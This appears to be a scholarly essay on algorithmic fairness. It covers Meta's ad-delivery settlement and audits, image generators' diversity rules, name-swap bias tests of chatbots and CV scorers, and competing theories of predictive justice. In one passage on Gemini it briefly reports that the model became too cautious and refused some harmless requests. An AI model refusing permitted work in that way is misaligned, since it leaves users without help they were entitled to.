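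Meta does not give this model the user's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) objects that, if the system works, the effect is the same as using those traits directly. That is true of who sees the ads, but under US law it also matters how a company reached a result, and using race to set someone's bid would look much more like disparate treatment. Because the case settled, no judge had to decide whether the indirect method avoids the problem.

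The agreement required Meta to keep the variance within limits for these shares of its housing advertisements:

| | At least 300 views | At least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months. According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), it confirmed in its first two reports that Meta had met the targets. But Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and could not run its own test advertisements.

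### Meeting the targets without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues show that Meta could meet these targets while doing little for the people the agreement was meant to help. Suppose an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. With an evenly split baseline, its variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen it. The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race by correcting only the smallest 81 percent of advertisements, which would leave most views uncorrected. Nobody has shown that Meta used these loopholes.

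Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying two copies of the same advertisements. They labelled one copy as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. Because Meta can reject unlabelled housing advertisements, they used six advertisements for other things, such as golf, hair products and university courses. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget. In all 18 tests for race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it, so the system did what the agreement required.

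However, across all 36 tests it reduced the average number of people reached by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching them by 12 percent. With a fixed budget, these are largely the same finding. In four of six tests of a hair-product advertisement, both groups being compared saw less of it. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

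The objection is weaker than it looks when the advertisement is for a single flat. Suppose the advertisement would have reached 600 men and 400 women, and the system cuts this to 400 of each. No additional women see it, but because only one household can rent the flat, the probability that a woman gets it rises from 40 to 50 percent if every viewer has the same chance. If the advertisement is for a university course with empty places, the 200 men who no longer see it may lose an opportunity without any woman gaining one.

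Meta could probably have avoided much of the loss. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most tests, these campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Landlords can't do this because Meta bars them from targeting by gender, so Meta would have to split the budget for them using its estimates of race. Splitting the budget would be easier to explain to an auditor but harder to defend against a claim of disparate treatment. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) suggests asking users which opportunities they want to hear about instead of relying on the platform's guess.

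Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements in October 2023, without publishing targets. The extension appears to have had much less effect than the system had on housing advertisements. The audience for the hair-product advertisement was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system, about 43 percent with a housing label, and 55 to 60 percent with a job or credit label. These figures come from three repetitions of one advertisement, but they suggest that the legal targets mattered.

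When the two sides agreed the targets, the Justice Department announced that the court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta would keep the system running. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta still had a special category for housing advertisements in August, but this does not show that the system was still adjusting bids.

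When the agreement ends, so does the government's promise not to sue Meta over related claims. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the current administration opposes disparate impact claims and is unlikely to bring one. That leaves private claimants to sue, and they would need ad delivery data that only Meta has.

### A hundred doctors and one historical scene

Image generators also raise fairness problems that appear only across many outputs, but there is no agreed baseline for judging them. Suppose 100 people each ask for a picture of "a doctor" in a country where 40 percent of doctors are women. A generator that always draws a doctor of the more common gender produces 100 men. Each picture is a reasonable answer, but each user sees only one, so no user can see the pattern.

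The developer could correct this by making the generator draw a woman with 40 percent probability each time it draws a person. It would then produce about 40 women, usually between 30 and 50. A user who asks for four pictures would still get four men 13 percent of the time, so she could not tell from her own results which version she was using.

If a user asks for a picture of the signing of the US Constitution in 1787, the same rule would make about 16 of the 39 signers women, though all of them were white men. The developer wanted variety across requests that leave a person's sex open, but applied the rule to every person in every picture, including people whose sex is historically documented.

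Google made a mistake of this kind in February 2024. Users who asked its Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people, and its pictures of America's founders included people who were not white. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people that month. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google restored the feature later that year.

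A better rule would vary a trait only when the request leaves it open, with probabilities that suit the request. "A doctor in London in 1850" would nearly always be a man. But "a king at a feast" could be for a history lesson or a fantasy game, and the generator may lack the information to distinguish them.

The 40 percent figure is also disputable. It matches the profession, while 50 percent would roughly match the population, and a developer who wanted to counter a stereotype might choose a higher figure. A person who misses a housing advertisement may miss out on a home, whereas nobody loses an opportunity because of one picture of a male doctor. The concern is that millions of such pictures influence what people expect a doctor to look like. This is a good reason for variety, but it gives the developer more latitude than Meta has with housing advertisements.

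Instructions to a chatbot have the same limitation as a rule for single pictures. Raman and colleagues quote an instruction from the Chinese company DeepSeek that tells its model to keep responses "socially unbiased and positive in nature". A model could follow this instruction in every response and still draw 100 male doctors.

### Changing only a name

Researchers can test for one kind of bias by submitting the same request under two different names. The method comes from field experiments in which economists sent employers matching CVs under names that suggested different races. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), researchers at OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name. When asked for simple projects for "ECE", an older model suggested early childhood education projects if the user had a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects if the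 user had a man's. Either answer is sensible by itself, so the stereotype is visible only when the two are compared.

The researchers used another language model to compare answers across many real conversations, so that staff did not have to read them. They found no difference in overall quality between groups, and harmful stereotypes in roughly 0.1 percent of cases, though the rate was higher for older models on some tasks. At 0.1 percent, the risk to one user is low, but 100 million such conversations would include about 100,000 answers with harmful stereotypes. Raman and colleagues note that the study depended on private data that only OpenAI has, and that a company's priorities can limit what its own researchers examine.

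Later research made the results harder to interpret. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies of newer models find a preference for groups that earlier models disadvantaged. It also cites work from 2025 in which reformatting a CV moved it in the rankings about as far as changing the name did. A tester who swaps a name and sees the score change therefore needs to know how much the score would have changed anyway.

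Ul Haq and colleagues measured this background variation, or *noise floor*, in a recruitment audit in November 2026. They had four models score 572 CVs for 11 jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran the unchanged CVs seven times, then added one line to each, giving either a name or a stated trait such as "female". GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are general-purpose language models, while JEV and Laya are *decision models*, which choose among fixed options instead of writing text.

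| | Typical variation in a CV's score between runs | Top-five CVs that drop out when nothing changes | Top-five CVs that drop out after the added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.5 points | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| Laya | 0 points | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

JEV showed small but statistically reliable biases. The largest was a 0.37-point gap favouring candidates whose CVs stated an African origin over those whose CVs stated a North American one. Across 55 shortlist places, the added line displaced at most about three more candidates than an ordinary rerun did.

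The two GPT-6 models showed no statistically significant bias in scores or ranks, but this is weak evidence that they have none. Stating that a candidate was female raised her score by 0.33 points with GPT-6 Luna and by 0.12 with JEV, yet only JEV's effect was significant, because its estimate was more precise. If a GPT-6 Luna score typically varies by 4.1 points, the difference between two scores varies by about 5.8, and the average difference over 572 CVs has an error of roughly 0.24 points, compared with about 0.03 for JEV. Running each version of each CV 16 times would reduce GPT-6 Luna's error to about 0.06.

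The shortlist figures from the two tests are also hard to compare, because the researchers rescored every CV in the rerun test but changed one CV at a time in the name test and kept the other scores fixed. That may be why GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists changed less after a name change than after a rerun with unchanged CVs.

Laya always gives the same answer to the same CV, but adding almost any line lowered a candidate by a place or two, whichever group the line indicated. It was also hardly better than chance at separating suitable candidates from unsuitable ones, so a consistent tool isn't necessarily useful. Inconsistency is also harmful, since nearly a third of the candidates GPT-6 Luna shortlisted were chosen partly because of random variation between runs. However, a noisy tool does not reject the same person every time, as the shared tool discussed under *Workday* can.

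A name test shows that the name caused a difference in scores if nothing else in the CV changes and the difference exceeds the noise. This is stronger evidence than a gap in selection rates, which can have many causes. But an average can hide biases that cancel out. If a woman's name adds three points for nursing jobs and subtracts three for engineering jobs, a test with equal numbers of both will show no average difference. A name can also suggest class, age or nationality, so the tester may misidentify which trait caused the difference.

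More importantly, a tool can pass the test perfectly and still put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose it deducts ten points for a career gap. Swapping "Emily" for "Greg" on a CV doesn't change the score, but if more women than men have gaps, fewer women reach the interview. The test detects something close to disparate treatment and can miss disparate impact. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore write that their results "do not certify any model as fair for hiring", and they recommend audits with real applicants.

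### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model?

Raman and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair without considering its uses, and that its provider does not know most of them. A regulator can apply the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups, to a hiring system, but not to a model that also writes poems and summarises contracts, because such a model has no selection rate.

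The same behaviour can also be right in one use and wrong in another. Raman and colleagues give the example that altering a model so it never produces racially discriminatory language might make it useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes. Similarly, a health chatbot should consider a user's sex when she asks about abdominal pain, but a loan model should not consider it when estimating whether she will repay.

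Their division of harms into model, system and society levels shows what a test of the model alone leaves out. Melanoma detectors are often more accurate on lighter skin, which is a disparity at the model level. At the system level, a doctor who trusts the detector will miss the same cancers it does, but one who orders a biopsy whenever she is unsure may catch them. At the society level, the harm grows if the clinics that serve mostly darker-skinned patients cannot afford a dermatologist and other clinics can.

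Complaints would not reveal most of these patterns. Raman and colleagues point out that incident reports miss subtle harms such as erasure, where a group does not appear at all. The users who asked for a doctor and got a man had nothing to report. Investigators need large samples of real use and, often, information about which groups the users belong to. Collecting that information can endanger people such as non-citizens, so Raman and colleagues want organisations to restrict who can see it.

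The main reply is that developers still control much of the pattern. Google chose how Gemini would vary the people in its pictures, and users could not change that setting. Raman and colleagues agree that providers often keep significant control and resources, and they do not want shared responsibility to excuse those providers.

Developers are also better able to measure small effects. An employer who tested GPT-6 Luna once on 50 CVs would get an estimate with an error of about 0.8 points, more than twice the largest gap in the recruitment audit. The developer can reduce that error by running the test on 100,000 CVs.

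This reply supports narrower guarantees than a certificate of fairness. For example, a developer could state that, for a given version and set of instructions, changing a candidate's name moves the average score by less than half a point in every occupation tested. An employer could rely on that statement until the next update, but would still have to justify the scoring criteria, the cut-off and the treatment of career gaps, because the developer chose none of them.

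## Two proposals: hold the model to account, or redesign the bureaucracy

A developer who can vouch for only some of a model's properties needs to know which of them matter morally. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model must work as well as it reasonably can for disadvantaged groups, however people later use its predictions. Arvind Narayanan thinks that the statistical properties of models have little to do with justice and that reformers should redesign the organisations that use them.

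### Predictive justice

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone argue that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They start from the empirical claim that sensors, censuses and medical research tend to be based on advantaged people as the normal case and work less well for others, which helps keep them disadvantaged. If this is true, developers have reason to give disadvantaged groups priority, both to make up for past neglect and to avoid adding to it.

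The principle does not require equal performance. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even models that are the best possible for every group generally perform better for some groups than for others, because health risks are distributed differently within each group. A developer could close such a gap only by making the model worse for someone.

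In a handout for a 2023 conference talk, Lazar explains why he and Stone judge a model separately from the decisions it supports. One reason is that the justification could otherwise be circular. Suppose an agency stops a woman's benefits because a model predicts that she is cheating. If the agency also defends the model by saying it leads to the right decisions, it is using the decision to justify the prediction that was supposed to justify the decision.

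They also worry about engineers who judge predictions by their political results. An engineer who thinks poor people should get more loans could raise their predicted chance of repayment. The bank would no longer know its risks, and nobody with the authority to set lending policy would have agreed to the change.

Lazar and Stone therefore want engineers to test a model at every cut-off that a decision-maker could reasonably choose. Suppose that with a cut-off of 80 percent, a bank using a model refuses 10 percent of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. With a cut-off of 85 percent, it refuses 12 percent of those in one group and 25 percent of those in the other. An engineer would miss this disparity by testing only the lower cut-off, but can find it by testing both, without choosing the bank's policy.

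### What makes the wrong better or worse

The seriousness of a predictive injustice depends first on how much of the gap is avoidable. The gap in Hedden's rooms of coins is unavoidable, because coins with a 60 percent chance of landing heads are harder to predict than coins with an 80 percent chance. Lazar and Stone call this kind of gap an innocent statistical artefact and think it mitigates the injustice.

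An objectionable cause makes the injustice worse. One example is exam-monitoring software that works less well for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. A government or large technology company also does a more serious wrong by endorsing a model than a small contractor does by endorsing the same one, because it has more power.

Lazar and Stone agree with Hedden that his program wrongs nobody, but they think the example leaves out everything that could make a gap unjust. Nobody in either room is disadvantaged, and nothing depends on the predictions. If the game went on for many rounds and wrong predictions cost people money, it would begin to look unfair, especially if the people in the second room were already poor.

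The last step of this reply is less convincing. Nobody can predict a 60 percent coin better than the program does, however much money is involved, so the program still satisfies Lazar and Stone's own principle. Any new unfairness seems to come from whoever attached the costs to the predictions, as Hedden could point out.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, object that the principle misses a difference between two ways of deciding where to send police patrols. One algorithm predicts crime from historical records. The other scans footage from evenly distributed cameras after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where more innocent people then face stops and searches, but the first seems less fair. Loi and colleagues think this is because old crime records would lose much of their predictive value in a society without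 segregation and disinvestment, while video of a crime would still be good evidence. They recommend more caution about punitive uses of evidence whose predictive value depends on injustice.

Their test is useful, but they slightly understate what Lazar and Stone can say in reply. Lazar and Stone hold that a performance gap is worse if it comes from training a model on data from an unjust past, which applies to the crime records but not to the cameras. The objection is stronger when a model has no avoidable gap, because there is then nothing for the unjust past to make worse.

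### How much is disproportionate?

The principle depends on the word "disproportionate", but the handout gives no way to measure disproportion. Suppose a developer can choose among four models for a population of 1,000 people in disadvantaged group A and 9,000 in advantaged group B.

| | Correct in group A | Correct in group B | Wrong predictions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80% | 90% | 1,100 |
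| Model 2 | 84% | 90% | 1,060 |
| Model 3 | 87% | 88% | 1,210 |
| Model 4 | 88% | 82% | 1,740 |

The current model is unjust because model 2 is better for group A and no worse for group B. Model 4 goes too far on almost any view, since it takes six points from group B to give group A one more point than model 3 does.

The choice between models 2 and 3 is harder. Moving from model 2 to model 3 lowers the error rate for group A by three percentage points and raises it for group B by two, which looks acceptable to anyone who gives group A priority. But in absolute numbers, model 3 makes 30 fewer mistakes about group A and 180 more about group B, or six new mistakes for each one it avoids. Judging by absolute numbers also means that the smaller a minority is, the less it can demand. If the group sizes were reversed, the same percentages would mean 270 fewer mistakes about group A and only 20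 more about group B.

Lazar and Stone call their principle political, not welfarist, so they presumably would not just minimise the total number of mistakes. They still need to decide how much a mistake about one group counts relative to a mistake about another, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. This weakens their claim that predictive justice can be the engineers' own responsibility, separate from political choices.

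Building model 2 could also be expensive, because the developer might have to collect data from thousands more members of group A. The principle mentions only lost performance for advantaged groups, so read literally, it would require almost any expense. A workable version would limit the cost, and the limit could be higher for large companies than for small ones.

Improvements like model 2 are probably common, so the principle has some force even without an exact exchange rate. Emily Black and colleagues, quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, report that almost every prediction problem has several equally accurate models. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) explains two ways to find a model that works better for a minority. A developer can give the minority's cases more weight in training, or use a more complex model if a simple one fits only the majority. Either may improve accuracy for the minority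 without reducing it for anyone else.

### A list of duties for modellers and decision-makers

Scantamburlo and colleagues take a position between that of Lazar and Stone and that of Narayanan. A prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it, so in their view COMPAS does not discriminate by itself, but judges who rely on its scores may.

Suppose a company builds a diagnostic model that works badly for Black patients and never releases it. Lazar and Stone can already criticise the model, while Scantamburlo and colleagues would find nothing unfair yet. Lazar and Stone say that a model can be unjust independently of its downstream effects, but they excuse Hedden's program partly because nothing depends on its predictions. These claims are consistent if injustice depends on the kind of use a model is meant for rather than on what happens to particular people.

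The disagreement has less practical effect than one might expect, because Scantamburlo and colleagues still give the modeller duties. The decision-maker must say what the model should predict and which groups to consider. The modeller must then supply:

- a probability for each person, and evidence of how well the model performs
- for each group, a way to convert the model's scores into accurate probabilities
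- for each group, the distribution of those probabilities.

This list can be used to assign fault in a loan decision. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 80, 88 percent of group A and 76 percent of group B would repay. A bank that reads the score as a probability and requires 85 percent will refuse them all, including those in group A, who meet its standard. If the modeller gave the bank the conversion from score to repayment probability for each group and the bank ignored it, the bank is at fault. If the bank asked for the conversion and the modeller supplied only the scores, the modeller is at fault. If the bank never said which groups mattered, the bank is at fault, because the modeller could not have prepared the conversion.

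A modeller who supplies only a yes-or-no prediction may unintentionally make the bank's decision. Developers often tune such predictions for accuracy, which puts the cut-off at 50 percent, far below what this bank needs. The modeller can instead build a fairness requirement into the training, but only if the bank fixes its decision rule beforehand. If the bank later changes that rule, the model may no longer meet the requirement. Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore want models that work across the full range of probabilities, similar to Lazar and Stone's advice to test every reasonable cut-off.

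### Why Narayanan distrusts model statistics

Narayanan argues that a model's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced a risk tool for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The economist Megan Stevenson found that the tool was no more biased than the judges had been. Within the same county, releases increased by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities.

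Suppose, for example, that rural judges release 10 more defendants in every 100 after adopting a tool, and urban judges release 2 more. If 70 percent of white defendants and 20 percent of Black defendants appear before rural judges, the release rate rises by 7.6 percentage points for white defendants and 3.6 for Black defendants. An auditor who tested only the tool would not find this difference.

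A model can also be useless without being biased. Narayanan describes Retorio, a program that assesses job applicants from video. Journalists found that it gave the same video much higher scores when they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Narayanan thinks such a tool demeans applicants by making them perform for a machine, even if it treats every race and sex alike. Employers use these tools mainly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the burden falls mostly on poorer people. An audit of one employer's tool would not show this, because its data would not include people who never face such a test, such as software engineers.

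He traces the persistence of algorithmic harm to three causes:

- A statistical disparity is often a symptom of a broken institution, which needs its own reform movement.
- Agencies leave out explanations and appeals, as they did in the Dutch childcare scandal. These protections require staff, so they reduce the savings that made automation attractive.
- Some disputes are political. In 2016 journalists found that white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust but thinks scholars cannot settle how much of the country's past injustice Amazon must correct.

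### Designing an algorithmic bureaucracy

Narayanan proposes studying the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", meaning the organisation that makes the decisions, its software and staff, and the people it decides about. He uses "bureaucracy" without the usual negative meaning and includes private companies. He divides its work into values and goals, policies, and the adjudication of individual cases.

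Officials rarely state their values in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that they discover what they value by choosing among concrete policies. But a machine-learning model needs an explicit goal before training starts. If officials do not provide one, engineers may choose whatever is easiest to measure. Narayanan believes this happened in organ transplantation, where, with little public debate, algorithms came to favour benefits such as life-years gained over other moral considerations. He wants goals that the public can read and that officials can revise once they see which policies a model produces.

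At the policy level, he recommends comparing costs that agencies usually treat as fixed. Suppose a city has $1 million for grants of $1,000. It can spend $200,000 on a model and give 800 grants, 80 percent of them to people in serious need. Or it can use a simple income rule that costs almost nothing and give 1,000 grants, 70 percent of them to people in serious need. The model is more accurate, but the simple rule helps more people in serious need, 700 compared with 640.

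Cut-offs need the same scrutiny. Stevenson and the legal scholar Sandra Mayson asked survey participants whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. Participants considered even short periods in jail so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to detain. Other survey methods might give a different answer, but comparing error rates between groups would not have raised the question of whether a risk score can justify detention.

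Individual cases require discretion because no policy covers every situation. For example, Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, saw a picture of a white family with a Black child, captioned "a home is ...". Her manager would not remove it, apparently because the rules did not cover a picture and a caption that were racist only in combination. Narayanan would like software that recognises unusual cases, explains its decisions and passes the cases it can't handle to a human. In 2025 he thought such software was not close, and recommended that predictive tools support officials in the meantime.

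### The models that somebody repaired

Narayanan concedes that companies and governments have dealt with some discriminatory models. He lists Meta's Variance Reduction System, Amazon's decision to scrap a CV screener biased against women, and changes by British police to a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits pressure from campaigners, journalists and lawyers.

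Amazon abandoned its screener and Meta adjusted the bids in its auctions, so these examples do not all support a duty to repair models. But in each case, a disparity in what the software did was good evidence of a wrong, and someone could act on it without reforming the whole institution. If calling a model unfair were a category error, like calling a number heavy, there could be no such cases. Narayanan's evidence supports the weaker claim that a model's statistics are seldom enough to show whether a system is just.

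He also reports that organisations have been much more willing to fix disparities than to provide real appeals. This suggests that disparities matter less than campaigners assume, but it is also a practical reason to keep model-level duties, which a regulator can enforce while slower reforms continue.

### Like cases in an unjust society

Lazar and Stone look for injustice in a model's performance. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that even a highly accurate model can be procedurally unjust, because it may treat unlike cases alike.

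Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach compare four mortgage applicants with the same high risk of default. One is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Two are a couple in a neighbourhood that lenders once refused to serve, with underfunded schools and a polluting road nearby. The fourth has not suffered comparable injustice. The lender refuses all four and appears to have treated like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the cases are alike only if credit risk is all that matters. The model will stay accurate as long as the injustice continues, so its accuracy gives the lender no reason to notice the difference between the applicants.

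They conclude that people who use such models must not form beliefs too quickly from uncertain outputs. A loan officer should ask how injustice may have affected an applicant and, if the answer is unclear, suspend judgement and gather more information. In the mother's case, the officer might learn that a nursery has opened nearby and that the employment gaps are unlikely to recur. The score would then overstate the risk, and the extra inquiry would help both the mother and the bank.

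The argument is less helpful if the inquiry confirms the risk. A loan that the mother cannot repay would damage her credit record, and the fourth applicant could fairly ask why the mother received better terms at the same risk. The bank might offer a smaller loan, but a government could do more by funding childcare. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions is often better. Their proposal also relies on the judgement of individual officials. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County reduced racial disparities by using their judgement, but officials' judgement increased them in the bail study.

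### Judging the path

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, criticise a different assumption, that fairness is an end state a model or institution either has or lacks. They would judge the whole path of change, including how long people wait, what happens if others do not cooperate, and whose view of society the planners use.

Suppose one reform cuts the gap in approval rates between two groups from 20 points to 8 at once and keeps it there. Another leaves the gap at 20 points for three years and then cuts it to 2. If we add up the gap year by year, the quick reform has the smaller total for the first eight years, the totals are equal after nine, and the slow reform has the smaller total from then on. But the total ignores that the gap affects different people in different years. Someone who needs a loan in the second year gains nothing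 from a smaller gap in the tenth. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore deny that the value of a path is simply the sum of its value at each moment. A slower path may also be worth the delay if planners learn something from it, as researchers do from a clinical trial.

The point about cooperation draws on simulations of a job market in which only some employers aim for equal hiring rates. Applicants learn which ones do and apply to them more often. Suppose a fair employer receives 400 applications from a disadvantaged group and hires 40 people, while another employer receives 100 and hires 10. Both hire 10 percent, so an auditor who compares rates will see no difference, although the fair employer hires four times as many people from the group. In the simulations, one version of the policy lost much of its benefit when a few employers did not take part. A more robust version concentrated disadvantaged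 workers at the participating firms, which segregated the workforce.

Fazelpour and colleagues would accept a less ambitious policy if it still worked when some employers ignored it. This is sensible for Narayanan's reformers as well as for engineers, because a redesigned agency can also fail to get the cooperation it depends on. The advice implies a continuing duty to measure and revise, which a regulator would have to assign because no single employer can observe the whole market.

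### Who answers when a system fails

If fairness obligations apply to the whole system, everyone in it can blame someone else. Suppose an agency wrongly stops a woman's payments. The software company says that staff make the decisions, the caseworker says he followed the score, and the director says the legislature wrote the rules. Narayanan describes vendors who do something similar. They sell their tools as full automation, then, when mistakes emerge, rely on fine print saying that a human must make the final decision.

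The best reply is that one organisation can have the duty to correct an unfairness that many parties contributed to. The agency chose the software, employs the caseworker and can restore the payments, so it should answer to the woman for the whole decision. It can then pursue the company under their contract. Narayanan's three levels can also help divide responsibility within the agency, and Scantamburlo and colleagues' list can help divide it between the agency and its supplier. The *Workday* and SCHUFA rulings show that courts can give a supplier duties of its own.

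This reply does not work when no organisation has authority over the others. If ten employers each buy the same screening tool, none of them can be held responsible for the applicants whom all ten reject. A regulator would first have to create that responsibility, for example by requiring the vendor to count those applicants.

Duties attached to models have the opposite weakness, because a developer can fulfil them while the institution remains unjust. Fazelpour and colleagues imagine a job serving customers in a very racist society. A model may correctly predict that a well-qualified minority candidate will do worse than a less qualified rival because customers will treat the minority candidate badly. The model could be equally accurate for both groups and so satisfy Lazar and Stone's principle, yet an employer who followed its predictions would be giving in to the racism. In *Beyond “Fairness”*,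 Sabera similarly argues that criminal punishment based on predictions violates people's right to be treated as individuals, even if the predictions are fair and accurate.

Lazar and Stone can accept both arguments, because they say that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more than predictive justice, and their principle states only one condition a model has to meet. A more troubling possibility is that meeting this condition will protect a bad institution from criticism. Narayanan reports that vendors of hiring software gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding any test of whether their products worked, but he admits that it is hard to establish whether small improvements delay larger reforms. His evidence is a reason to require tests of validity as well as bias, not to stop testing for bias.

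### Two cases that separate location from duty

The disagreement over the exam-monitoring software is mainly about where the injustice lies. Lazar and Stone find it in the model, Scantamburlo and colleagues in the university's use of the model to accuse students, and Narayanan in a disciplinary process that may offer no real appeal. But all of them can agree that the vendor should disclose and reduce the gap, and that the university should not punish a student because of a flag alone. The dispute affects anyone's obligations mainly before the software is in use, or if the university checks every flag so carefully that no innocent student suffers.

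All sides can accept that segregation and unequal incomes probably lie behind the pattern of Amazon's delivery areas, but they disagree about Amazon's duties. If Amazon's software predicted costs equally well in every neighbourhood, its engineers would have nothing to correct under Lazar and Stone's principle. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would expect managers to ask why some neighbourhoods looked unprofitable before excluding them. Narayanan would leave the acceptable level of disparity to democratic politics, which may take years. In the meantime, Amazon's managers could extend delivery to the excluded neighbourhoods and accept the cost, without changing the software's predictions.
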